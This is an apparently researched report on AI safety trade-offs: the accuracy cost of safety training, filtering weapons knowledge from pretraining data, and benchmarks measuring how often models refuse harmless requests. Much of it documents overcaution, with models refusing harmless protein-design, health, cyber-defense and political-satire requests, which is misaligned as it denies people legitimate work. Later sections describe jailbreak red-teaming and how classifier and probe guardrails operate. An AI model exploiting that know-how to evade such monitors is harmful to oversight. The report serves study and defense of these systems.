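DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's accuracy by about 31 points and left it worse at reasoning than before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy the safety tax. The second row shows that training the model to reason had also made it less safe, more than tripling its rate of harmful answers.

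Not all the results, however, fit a simple trade of reasoning for safety. After training on SafeChain, the model LIMO lost 8 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, yet its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A reasoning model from DeepSeek lost only 1 point, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that its loss was small because SafeChain's examples came from another DeepSeek model and so resembled what this one would have written. If they are right, part of the loss in reasoning comes from training a model to imitate an unfamiliar style, and better-matched examples could reduce it.

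Training on DirectRefusal's 1,000 examples of short, fixed reasoning may also have made the models reason briefly about everything, including mathematics, where they need long reasoning. Training another copy on harmless questions with equally short reasoning could test this. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study that counts against this explanation, because safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and reasoning ability.

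Researchers disagree about whether the tax is avoidable. The team that made SafeChain had found that it improved reasoning on some tests, which Huang and colleagues could not confirm. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes as far as to define the tax as something that safety training will "inevitably" cause, although its evidence is that the remedies tried so far reduce the loss without quite removing it. A definition shouldn't settle that question. *SAVeR²* (2026) handles it better. If J(θ₀) is a model's reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) its score afterwards, the change is:

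Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

There is a tax only if Δ is negative, which researchers have to measure. *SAVeR²* proposes a training method meant to keep Δ at zero or above, using moderately difficult examples and rewards that a program can check. During safety training, another method freezes the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning. This later work mostly treats the tax as real but preventable.

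Huang and colleagues' figures probably overstate how much reasoning ability a commercial model loses through safety training. They trained a finished model only on safety examples, whereas a company can mix in mathematics, code and ordinary conversation. The company can also measure reasoning during training and make changes if the score drops. But outsiders can't measure the loss in GPT-5 or Claude, because they would need a copy of the model without the safety training, and only the company could make one.

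### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, so a jailbreak may still extract it. If the model never learned how to do something, no wording of the request can extract that knowledge.

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict a huge collection of text. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic in which a classifier scored every document in this collection for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers removed the documents that scored above a chosen threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. They trained a second model on the same number of unfiltered documents.

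They tested both with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to such weapons. Filtering reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the researchers describe this as a relative reduction of 33%, from 8.7 points above guessing to 5.8. That calculation is fair, but the unfiltered model did little better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence of what filtering would do to a far more capable model.

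At the chosen setting, the researchers found no significant loss of ability in prose, code, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Mathematics scores were noisy, rising at some settings and falling at others. An overly aggressive filter did most of its damage in chemistry and biology, as one would expect, since a filter that can't separate weapons research from medicine will remove both.

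Tests on AI-written documents were apparently a poor guide to how well filters would work on real ones. The best classifier in these tests was a large model given written instructions, which scored 0.96 on a combined measure of recall and precision. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on everything, so the researchers tried using it to recheck documents that the small one had flagged. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data.

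*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gave filtering a harder test. Its unfiltered model, with 6.9 billion parameters, scored about 50% on the biology part of WMDP, so there was more knowledge to remove. The filter first picks out documents that contain at least two terms from a list that includes words such as "pathogen". A small classifier can then review those documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing power as training, so the extra computation is a weak objection to filtering.

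The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities, although they had deliberately filtered too much rather than too little. In pretraining they used the word list alone, which removed 8.4% of all documents. For the final phase of training they tried the list both alone, which removed 9.4% of documents, and with the classifier's review, which removed 5.0%. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the documents the list had flagged. Acceptable documents that are removed are false positives too, but they are harder for a biologist to notice than a refusal, because missing knowledge may appear only as a vague or mistaken answer. Trusted access can't restore that knowledge unless the provider trains a second model for approved users.

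The filtered models were very hard to tamper with. The researchers trained them further, for up to 10,000 steps, on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. According to O'Brien, the filtered models learned from this training but still performed well below the unfiltered one.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if a document in the conversation or a search result contained it. Another technique, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped in that situation, but no combination of defenses the researchers tried withstood further training and supplied documents at once. For a proprietary model with web search, filtering therefore can't replace classifiers that check what the model reads.

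It isn't clear which proprietary models have had their training data filtered in this way. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies "are incredibly secretive" about pretraining. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for its 2025 open-weight model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model without outer layers

In 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI tried removing knowledge from a far larger model, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. It released the model in October and the weights in early November. Moonshot can't filter other people's copies, and Baptista (2026) explains in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that it has less ability to monitor their use or update their safeguards. Leaving knowledge out in training is therefore the main protection that those copies keep, and it has to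 work on the day of release.

Moonshot noticed that its model was getting better at hacking during training and traced this to security-related text in the data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then measured the effect on an internal test in which the model has to turn recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, into working attacks. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%.

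The removal doubled the failure rate, but the model still completes four tasks out of five. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Without the removal, the new model would have improved by about 57 points, so the removal took away only a sixth of the gain. Most of the model's skill at hacking seems to come with its skill at programming. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so anything K3 had already learned about security was still there. *Deep Ignorance* avoided that problem by training its models from scratch, and it dealt with a kind of biology that is easier to separate from the rest of what a model needs to know.

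Removing the security data from training appears to have left ordinary coding ability intact. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Ruling out a small loss would require running the same test on the version trained with the security data.

Making a model worse at writing working attacks affects all its users, including defenders, who also need those attacks. OpenAI kept this kind of ability in GPT-6 Astra and reserved it largely for users with trusted access. Moonshot can't restrict access this way once people have the weights.

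Moonshot aimed only to avoid advancing the frontier of hacking ability among openly available models, and by its own measurements it succeeded. The unfiltered Kimi would have overtaken DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test, but the released version did not. That frontier keeps advancing, however. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model matched, on three simulated networks, a model that Anthropic had released in June. Roughly that level of hacking ability is now available to anyone who downloads Kimi.

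## Test sets: how often models refuse harmless requests

Outsiders can't compare GPT-5 or Claude with a copy that never had safety training, but they can send the finished product harmless requests and count how many it refuses. A set of such requests is called an over-refusal test. Nearly every model answers everyday requests, so researchers look for harmless requests that sound dangerous. The results depend heavily on how researchers find these requests and who decides they are harmless.

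### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

According to Weidener and colleagues, XSTest was the first dedicated over-refusal test. Röttger and colleagues wrote it by hand and published it in 2024. Its 250 safe prompts include words with a second, violent meaning (a programmer may want to "kill" a frozen program), figures of speech, and alarming words in a safe setting. Models refused some plainly safe prompts that were worded like unsafe ones.

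*OR-Bench* (2024) automated most of this work. It rewrote harmful prompts into safe ones that still looked harmful, then had several AI moderators and some experts check the results. The dataset has 80,000 of these prompts, including a hard subset of 1,000. It also has 600 toxic prompts to check that a model with a low over-refusal rate still refuses what it should.

Most of the 80,000 prompts are easy. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) reports that models rarely refuse them, and that two open models represent them internally much like ordinary harmless prompts. The same two models represent the 1,000 hard prompts more like harmful ones. A model can therefore have a low over-refusal rate on the full set and a high one on the hard set. Neither rate estimates how often the model refuses real users, because they mostly ask about other things.

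Among the 32 models in OR-Bench, those that refused toxic prompts more often generally also refused harmless ones more often. The rank correlation was 0.878, where 1 would mean identical rankings. We should expect a high correlation if the models are about equally good at telling the two kinds of prompt apart and differ mainly in where their makers set the threshold for refusing.

This trade-off doesn't appear in every test, though. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful and harmless instructions for a robot that looks after patients. The correlation between obeying harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones was about −0.1, which could easily be chance. Over-refusal was also fairly rare, with 44 of the models refusing fewer than 10% of the harmless instructions. Perhaps these instructions were easier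 to tell from harmful ones than OR-Bench's, which are deliberately written to resemble harmful requests. If so, the trade-off appears mainly on requests that are hard to judge.

Companies sometimes publish results for only one of the two errors. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* from SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, reports that the model refused 97.9% of dangerous radiological and nuclear requests from FORTRESS, a test set that Scale AI published in 2025. It gives no refusal rate for harmless requests on the same subjects, so a model that refused every question about radiation could have scored higher.

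### RefusalBench: one task, three levels of risk

If a model answers a question about insulin but refuses one about anthrax, the reason could be the biological target or the kind of help the user wants. Weidener and colleagues designed RefusalBench to separate these two explanations and ran it in May 2026. It has 47 bundles of three protein-design prompts. In each bundle, the task stays essentially the same and only the target changes.

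The prompts in one bundle, for example, are requests for a protein that binds tightly to a target. In the harmless version, the target is EGFR, a human protein that several cancer drugs act on. In the borderline version, it is a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and in the dual-use version, it is a bacterial toxin that US authorities list as a select agent, meaning a potential threat to public health. The researchers sent all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each, and had language models from other companies classify the answers.

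They also wrote 15 clearly harmful prompts to check that each model could refuse at all. Youden's J, the share of harmful requests blocked minus the share of harmless ones blocked, can therefore use either the dual-use prompts or these 15 as the requests to block. The table gives both versions for seven of the models:

| Model | Harmless refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | All refused | J (dual-use) | J (clearly harmful) |
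|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

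On identical prompts, overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Kimi K2.6 refused the most, but it refused harmless prompts almost as often as dual-use ones, so its J is close to zero. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but first by J, at 0.787. Across all the models, the published rates imply a rank correlation of about 0.88 between refusing dual-use prompts and refusing harmless ones, almost the same as OR-Bench's figure. Grok departs from that pattern in a way a provider would want, refusing most dual-use prompts but relatively few harmless ones.

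Its training may explain part of this. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a policy of refusing requests with a clear intent to break the law. The company first trains the model on examples that reason about this policy, then uses reinforcement learning on harmful and benign requests together. In some domains, it borrows from OpenAI's work on safe completions.

Whether Grok deserves first place depends partly on whether a model should refuse the dual-use prompts. Weidener and colleagues assigned the tiers by looking up the target in public databases, regardless of the user's purpose. A request to design a protein that binds to a snake venom toxin would fall in the dual-use tier because the databases label venom proteins as toxins, but such a protein may neutralise the toxin, as an antivenom does. The researchers say that the dual-use prompts retain a legitimate research context.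 Someone who thinks that a laboratory should get help with antitoxins might prefer Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 17% of these prompts, to the Claude models, which refused them all.

The 15 clearly harmful prompts avoid this problem because they ask for actionable help towards a harmful goal and have no medical or defensive purpose. Grok still comes first, but Gemini's J rises from 0.13 to 0.92. But 15 prompts is a very small sample, and outsiders can't check the labels because the researchers withhold the wording for safety reasons.

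SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes two approaches among developers. Some refuse whenever in doubt, while others refuse very little and trust users. Kimi K2.6 and Llama 3.3 come close to these extremes, and neither distinguishes much between dangerous and harmless requests.

### A stricter Claude

RefusalBench includes three successive versions of Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 behaved almost identically. Opus 4.7 refused every prompt that Opus 4.6 had refused, plus 23 more, of which 21 were harmless. The share of harmless prompts refused therefore rose from about 33% to 77%, and J fell by 65%.

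Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration with no improvement in detecting dual-use requests. The change clearly hurts harmless users, but Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so Opus 4.7 couldn't do better on those. Anthropic might have tightened the system to stop disguised requests. RefusalBench doesn't contain any, so its results can't show whether the stricter version was harder to attack.

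Anthropic seems to have reversed part of the change. Weidener and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 on 29 May 2026 for their online leaderboard. It refused 57% of the harmless prompts and still refused all of the dual-use ones. Its J, which the leaderboard calculates from the clearly harmful prompts, was 0.43. Two of the three judges were new, because the old ones were no longer available, and the researchers advise caution in comparing the results. The leaderboard lists neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show how the guardrails of late 2026 perform on these prompts.

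Refusal rates also depended on the kind of task. On harmless human proteins, the four Claude models in the May test refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure, 33.9% to design a binder, 48.3% to design a sequence and 83.6% to design an enzyme. None of these prompts named a dangerous organism, so something other than such names must have triggered the refusals. Weidener and colleagues had ranked the tasks in advance by how directly someone could act on the answer, and refusals broadly followed that ranking.

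These rates matter more for an AI agent that carries out a whole project than for someone asking a single question, because one refusal is enough to stop the project unless a person steps in. If refusals were independent, a project that needed a structure, a sequence and a binder would get through all three steps about 31% of the time. They probably aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher.

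### Did the model refuse, or something around it?

Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, after adjusting for task and risk tier. The estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval about 6 to 78) because the panel included only four Anthropic models. The researchers attribute the difference to Anthropic's access path, meaning everything a request passes through on the way to an answer.

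The uniform reason recorded for Claude's refusals is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the scoring partly produced it. When a service returned a notice that it had filtered the content, the researchers recorded a refusal with safety policy as the reason, without showing the answer to the judges. Any external filter would have produced nearly uniform reasons under this rule.

The notices themselves are better evidence. All of Claude's refusals of the clearly harmful prompts were notices, as were the vast majority of its refusals in a follow-up test with different system prompts. But the notices might cover both a classifier's blocks and the model's own refusals, as the "refusal" label for Fable 5 later did, so they may not show which of the two was responsible.

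*Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards*, by the biology software company LatchBio, found a similar difference between companies. It reports that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model itself, while the other models it analysed relied overwhelmingly on moderation outside the model. Grok made no mistaken refusals on LatchBio's other biology tests. Some competitors refused harmless work such as designing cancer vaccines. These results are consistent with a model using the whole task to judge a request while a smaller filter relies on cruder signs. But Grok also differs from its competitors in policy and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of moving the decision into the model.

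One practitioner's account fits the high refusal rates. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who said of using frontier AI for bioengineering in May 2026 that "my daily experience is one of frustration". His comment suggests that RefusalBench's harmless prompts resemble some real work, but one quotation on a company's blog isn't enough to tell how common his experience is.

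### Health questions and the meaning of 80%

In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied OR-Bench's method to medicine. They collected 2,306 harmful health prompts from earlier tests and had Kimi K2, a model with few safety restrictions, rewrite them as harmless requests that a model might still refuse. Seven AI moderators then checked the 39,886 results, and the researchers kept the 31,920 that at least four moderators labelled harmless.

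Under this rule, up to three of the seven moderators may have flagged a prompt that the test treats as harmless. People checked whether a sample of the original harmful prompts were in the right categories, but they did not check whether the rewritten prompts were harmless. Some refusals counted as errors may therefore be reasonable.

The researchers ran 30 models and sorted the prompts by how many models refused them. Those that at least ten models refused went into the hard set, which has about 1,000 prompts. Here are the refusal rates for some of the models on that set:

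| Model | Biological or chemical harm | Self-harm | Mental abuse | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.0% | 84.5% | 74.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 77.5% | 61.4% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 83.5% | 36.6% | 38.2% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.7% | 39.4% | 61.8% | 46.9% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

According to the paper's summary, safety-optimised models frequently refuse up to 80% of hard harmless prompts. This is accurate, but the researchers chose only prompts that at least 10 of the 30 models had refused. The average refusal rate on this set therefore had to be at least 33%, however well the models handled the rest of the 31,920 prompts. The actual average was about 42%. The hard set is useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often a patient with a health question gets a refusal.

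The comparison shows that companies are cautious about different topics. Claude Opus 4.1 refused biological and chemical prompts about four times as often as Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini refused more of the prompts about mental abuse. Their overall refusal rates differ by only three percentage points, so the overall rate would give a toxicologist or a counsellor little help in choosing between them.

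Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger frontier models tend to be more likely to treat prompts as unsafe and refuse them, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-5 refused less than the smaller GPT-5 mini, and Alibaba's large commercial model, Qwen-Max, refused almost nothing. The maker's policy seems to matter more than size. A refusal rate of 0.1% is not necessarily good, since a model with no guardrails could achieve it, so the researchers also tested the models on toxic prompts.

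They also counted safe completions, which they defined as answers that acknowledged possible risks and gave substantial, accurate information. That definition is sensible for borderline questions, but it could reward needless hedging on harmless ones, because a correct answer without a warning would not count.

Such tests also give every refusal the same weight, even though two models that refuse the same number of health questions could do very different amounts of damage. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what medical answers leave out, criticizes the usual scoring for treating a refusal to tell a joke the same as a refusal to help someone decide how urgently a patient needs care. It instead scores omissions by how urgent the medical situation is.

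### Why one security test found almost no over-refusal

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes results from HackerBench, the company's internal set of hacking exercises, for its own models and those of two competitors. Each model had its maker's standard safeguards on:

| Model | Benign requests refused | Harmful and dual-use requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.8% |
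| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 35.7% |

Models still refuse legitimate requests from people who defend computer systems, although the figures above make over-refusal in computer security look practically solved. *Defensive Refusal Bias* analyses 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Models refused defensive requests 2.72 times as often when the requests contained security-sensitive words as when they had the same meaning in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means removing weaknesses before an attacker can use them.

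The gap probably comes mostly from the labels. SpaceXAI labels dual-use requests as ones a model should refuse. A defender who asks for a working attack to test a patch is making a dual-use request, so a refusal improves the model's HackerBench score even though the defender has reason to complain. Few people would expect a model to refuse the remaining benign tasks.

In its card for Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused no benign HackerBench tasks but refused every task in CyberGym, a test in which a model reproduces known software flaws, and gives it a CyberGym score of 0.0%. The Grok 4.6 card replaces that score with 78.1%, from Anthropic's own tests without safeguards. The model could evidently do most of this work, which defenders also need, but its guardrails had blocked all of it.

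The benign part of HackerBench may also be small. If GPT-5.5's 1.1% was a single refusal, there were about 90 benign tasks. A model that refuses none of 90 tasks could still have a true refusal rate of about 3%, so someone who makes dozens of harmless requests a day could be refused about once a day. SpaceXAI wrote the test and decided what each model should refuse, and its own models scored best. The figures may still be right, but a competitor with a different view of dual-use work could build a test with a different winner.

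### Political criticism

Researchers can avoid some disputes over labels by testing whether a model treats similar requests alike. In July 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, published a test of this kind for political speech. It covered ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, the researchers chose four targets, such as the head of government or the ruling party. They asked every model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each target, and repeated each request five times. They also asked for opinions, and for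 arguments and satire involving violence. In all, they collected 13,524 answers in March 2026.

The models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The researchers sent every request in English from an address in Australia, so the models had no sign that the user lived under the restrictive laws. The test included xAI's model, but the Board names only the other five companies in its summary when it describes models as less likely to criticise repressive governments.

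The models gave different reasons for refusing. Claude Opus 4 cited its own proper role and possible danger to individuals. Gemini 3 Pro said it could not produce material that violated Thailand's law against insulting the king. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders when the target was Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, but wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles. They evidently did not apply any such policy to everyone. The Board warns that a model's account of why it refused is not reliable evidence of the cause.

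Concern for the user could justify some difference. A protester in Thailand can be arrested over a flyer, and a person might reasonably mention that risk before helping. But a model could give the same warning without refusing, and it is hard to see how a limerick would endanger somebody in Australia. It is also unclear whether these refusals are over-refusals in the strict sense, because companies tell users to obey local law but rarely say how a model should apply foreign speech laws.

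The design can't show what caused the difference. Each group has only five places, and the places differ in more than their laws. For example, English-language training data probably contains far more satire of American presidents than of Cambodian ministers. The Oversight Board lists training data, alignment methods and deliberate restrictions as possible causes, but doesn't claim to know which one matters. The Board switched off the optional safety filters of the cloud services it used, so the refusals probably came from the models. A chatbot with its own filters and instructions might behave differently.

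The Board also found that models discouraged some political criticism in their answers, which a refusal rate does not measure. When asked for a yes-or-no opinion on a government or leader, the models refused about equally often for both groups of places. When they answered, they were more likely to advise against protesting the restrictive governments, often citing legal or physical danger.

### What graders count as a refusal

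Researchers usually automate the grading because there are thousands of answers to sort. The simplest method is to look for phrases such as "I can't help with that". Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* data release uses this method, as does *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), which compares the opening of each answer with a list of standard refusals. Under that rule, an answer that opens with a refusal but then gives a page of useful advice counts as an over-refusal.

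Phrase matching works well for flat refusals. When Weidener and colleagues compared it with their panel of AI judges on 150 prompts, the two methods agreed 97.3% of the time. In all four disagreements, the phrase matcher missed a hedged refusal. Models trained for safe completions give more mixed answers, so phrase matching is likely to become less accurate.

A language model used as a grader can judge the whole answer, but only by the categories it is given. OR-Bench sorts responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counts both kinds of refusal in its refusal rate. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test for models that also read images, notes that a safe completion may decline at first and then give a constructive partial answer. One grader could therefore count GPT-5's reply to the firework question as a refusal, while another could count it as help because it offered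 a checklist and a symbolic calculation. OR-Bench's researchers call refusal "a false binary" and recommend finer definitions.

Judges can also misclassify answers. In Weidener and colleagues' follow-up test, one of the three judges classified 58.1% of the answers as non-responsive, although many contained long technical explanations. The other two classified 17.3% and 10.5% that way. The researchers therefore stopped counting non-responsive answers as refusals in that test. Counting them can change a refusal rate considerably. DeepSeek R1's refusal rate on harmless prompts is 0.4% in the main table but 11.9% in the supplement, apparently because the supplement includes non-responsive answers.

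Over-refusal rates usually count only clear refusals, so an answer that gives a biologist half of a protocol counts as a success. Across all the models in RefusalBench, 20.0% of the answers to harmless prompts were strict refusals. The researchers classed another 18.0% as softer restrictions, mostly answers that added caveats and left out substantial parts of the task.

Nine of the 18 frontier models that Weidener and colleagues tested refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave partial help with at least 10% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial help with 64.3%. About a third of the nine models' partial answers mentioned a safety concern. The researchers say that such an answer could be anything from a full protocol with a disclaimer to harmless information on a related topic, and they haven't yet sorted the answers. Until experts do, Gemini's low refusal rate on these prompts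 could mean that it handles them carefully or that it gives away too much.

### Old prompts in new tests

Researchers still use test prompts from 2024. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, an August 2026 paper on a new way to train models, measures over-refusal with 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench. Reusing these tests allows comparisons over time, but their prompts have been public for years. Developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a model may then answer those prompts while still refusing new ones of the same kind. OR-Bench's creators planned regular updates for this reason.

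A hard set also gets out of date as models change. *Dialectics of Alignment* tested the small open model Mistral-7B on 913 of OR-Bench's hard prompts and measured a refusal rate of only 1.33%, even though it counted any answer that opened like a refusal as one. Evidently, not every model refuses the prompts that some models refused in 2024, and the set may not include the requests that the newest classifiers block by mistake.

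*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports the average of a model's refusal rates on XSTest and OR-Bench. XSTest has far fewer prompts, so each one affects the average about four and a half times as much as an OR-Bench prompt. A developer could therefore lower the reported rate noticeably by fixing a handful of misunderstandings about words like "kill", even if the model still refused the toxicologist's questions.

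## Expert attack tests: how much effort it takes to break a guardrail

Companies and governments use red-teaming, or authorised attacks, to measure how well guardrails hold up against people who may spend weeks rewording a question to get a forbidden answer. Test sets can't measure this because they put each question to a model in fixed words. The best-documented red-teaming tests concern Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters the company introduced in early 2025 and redesigned a year later.

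### Written rules, synthetic examples and a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filters should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the allowed categories include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the blocked ones include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers consider the allowed categories essential for limiting over-refusal, since a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry may learn to block all chemistry.

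Training a classifier takes many examples, and real requests for chemical weapons are rare. The researchers therefore had a language model without safety training write requests and answers for every category on both lists. They translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and added harmless requests and answers from contractors.

Anthropic then trained two language models as classifiers. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer while the model is writing it and estimates, after every token, how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer is cut off. To cover a new threat, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples instead of waiting for real cases.

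### The 2025 results

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system, and their best-known figures come from different versions.

The researchers gave human attackers ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to try on a prototype. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one attack that got detailed answers to all ten. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and submitted 113 reports. The model did not answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model in any of the reports. The most successful participant got six answers with about as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

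One report seemed to succeed, but only because a programming error let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer. The researchers reasonably concluded that the classifier hadn't failed, though a real attacker would still have received the text. Scoring errors, by contrast, probably made some attacks look more successful than they were, because many of the highest-scoring answers exploited the grading method and the researchers think they were much less useful than their scores suggest.

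The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that blocks that much traffic would probably be hard to get past.

To make the updated version usable, the researchers expanded the list of allowed content and reset the thresholds. They then attacked it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of the attacks succeeded against Claude without the filters and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a change small enough to be due to chance. They also increased computation by 23.7%.

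The 0.38 points apply only to a filter for chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the prototype's wider rules, the false positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%. They note that the increase in refusals was more noticeable on questions about chemistry, so a pharmacology student would have been refused more often than the average user.

Because machine-written attacks mostly recombine existing ideas, Anthropic invited the public in February 2025 to spend a week trying to get eight questions past a filter for chemical weapons. The 339 people who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used an attack that Anthropic judged to be borderline universal.

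Challengers broke a filter meant for practical use within a week, while the prototype, which blocked 44% of traffic, had survived two months. The conditions differed, though. The challengers learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have responded to the first successful attacks. Even so, the result is what one would expect if the prototype was robust partly because it blocked so much traffic.

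### The 2026 successor, step by step

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe three changes to this design, each of which they tested with paid attackers.

The first change was a new "exchange classifier", which reads the request and then follows the answer in that context. In the 2025 design, the filter that read the answer didn't have access to the request, so it couldn't tell whether a line such as "about 40 minutes, with the lid on" came from a rice recipe or from instructions for something dangerous. To compare the designs fairly, the researchers set both to refuse 0.1% of requests in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run, because a larger model had to read every answer.

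The second change reduced that cost by using a model about a third of the size to screen everything and pass roughly 10% of the traffic to the full classifier. The small model can be oversensitive because a false alarm at this stage uses some extra computation but doesn't block anyone. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper to run than the exchange classifier alone.

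The third change uses a linear probe to score harmfulness from Claude's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes each token. The probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds up the results. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the score takes very little extra computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't block an answer.

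A probe alone detected almost as many attacks as the separate classifier. The two made different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either one. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a drawback for scientists.

In the final system, a probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two, with 55% on the probe and 45% on the classifier.

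The table compares the versions. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100 |
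| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
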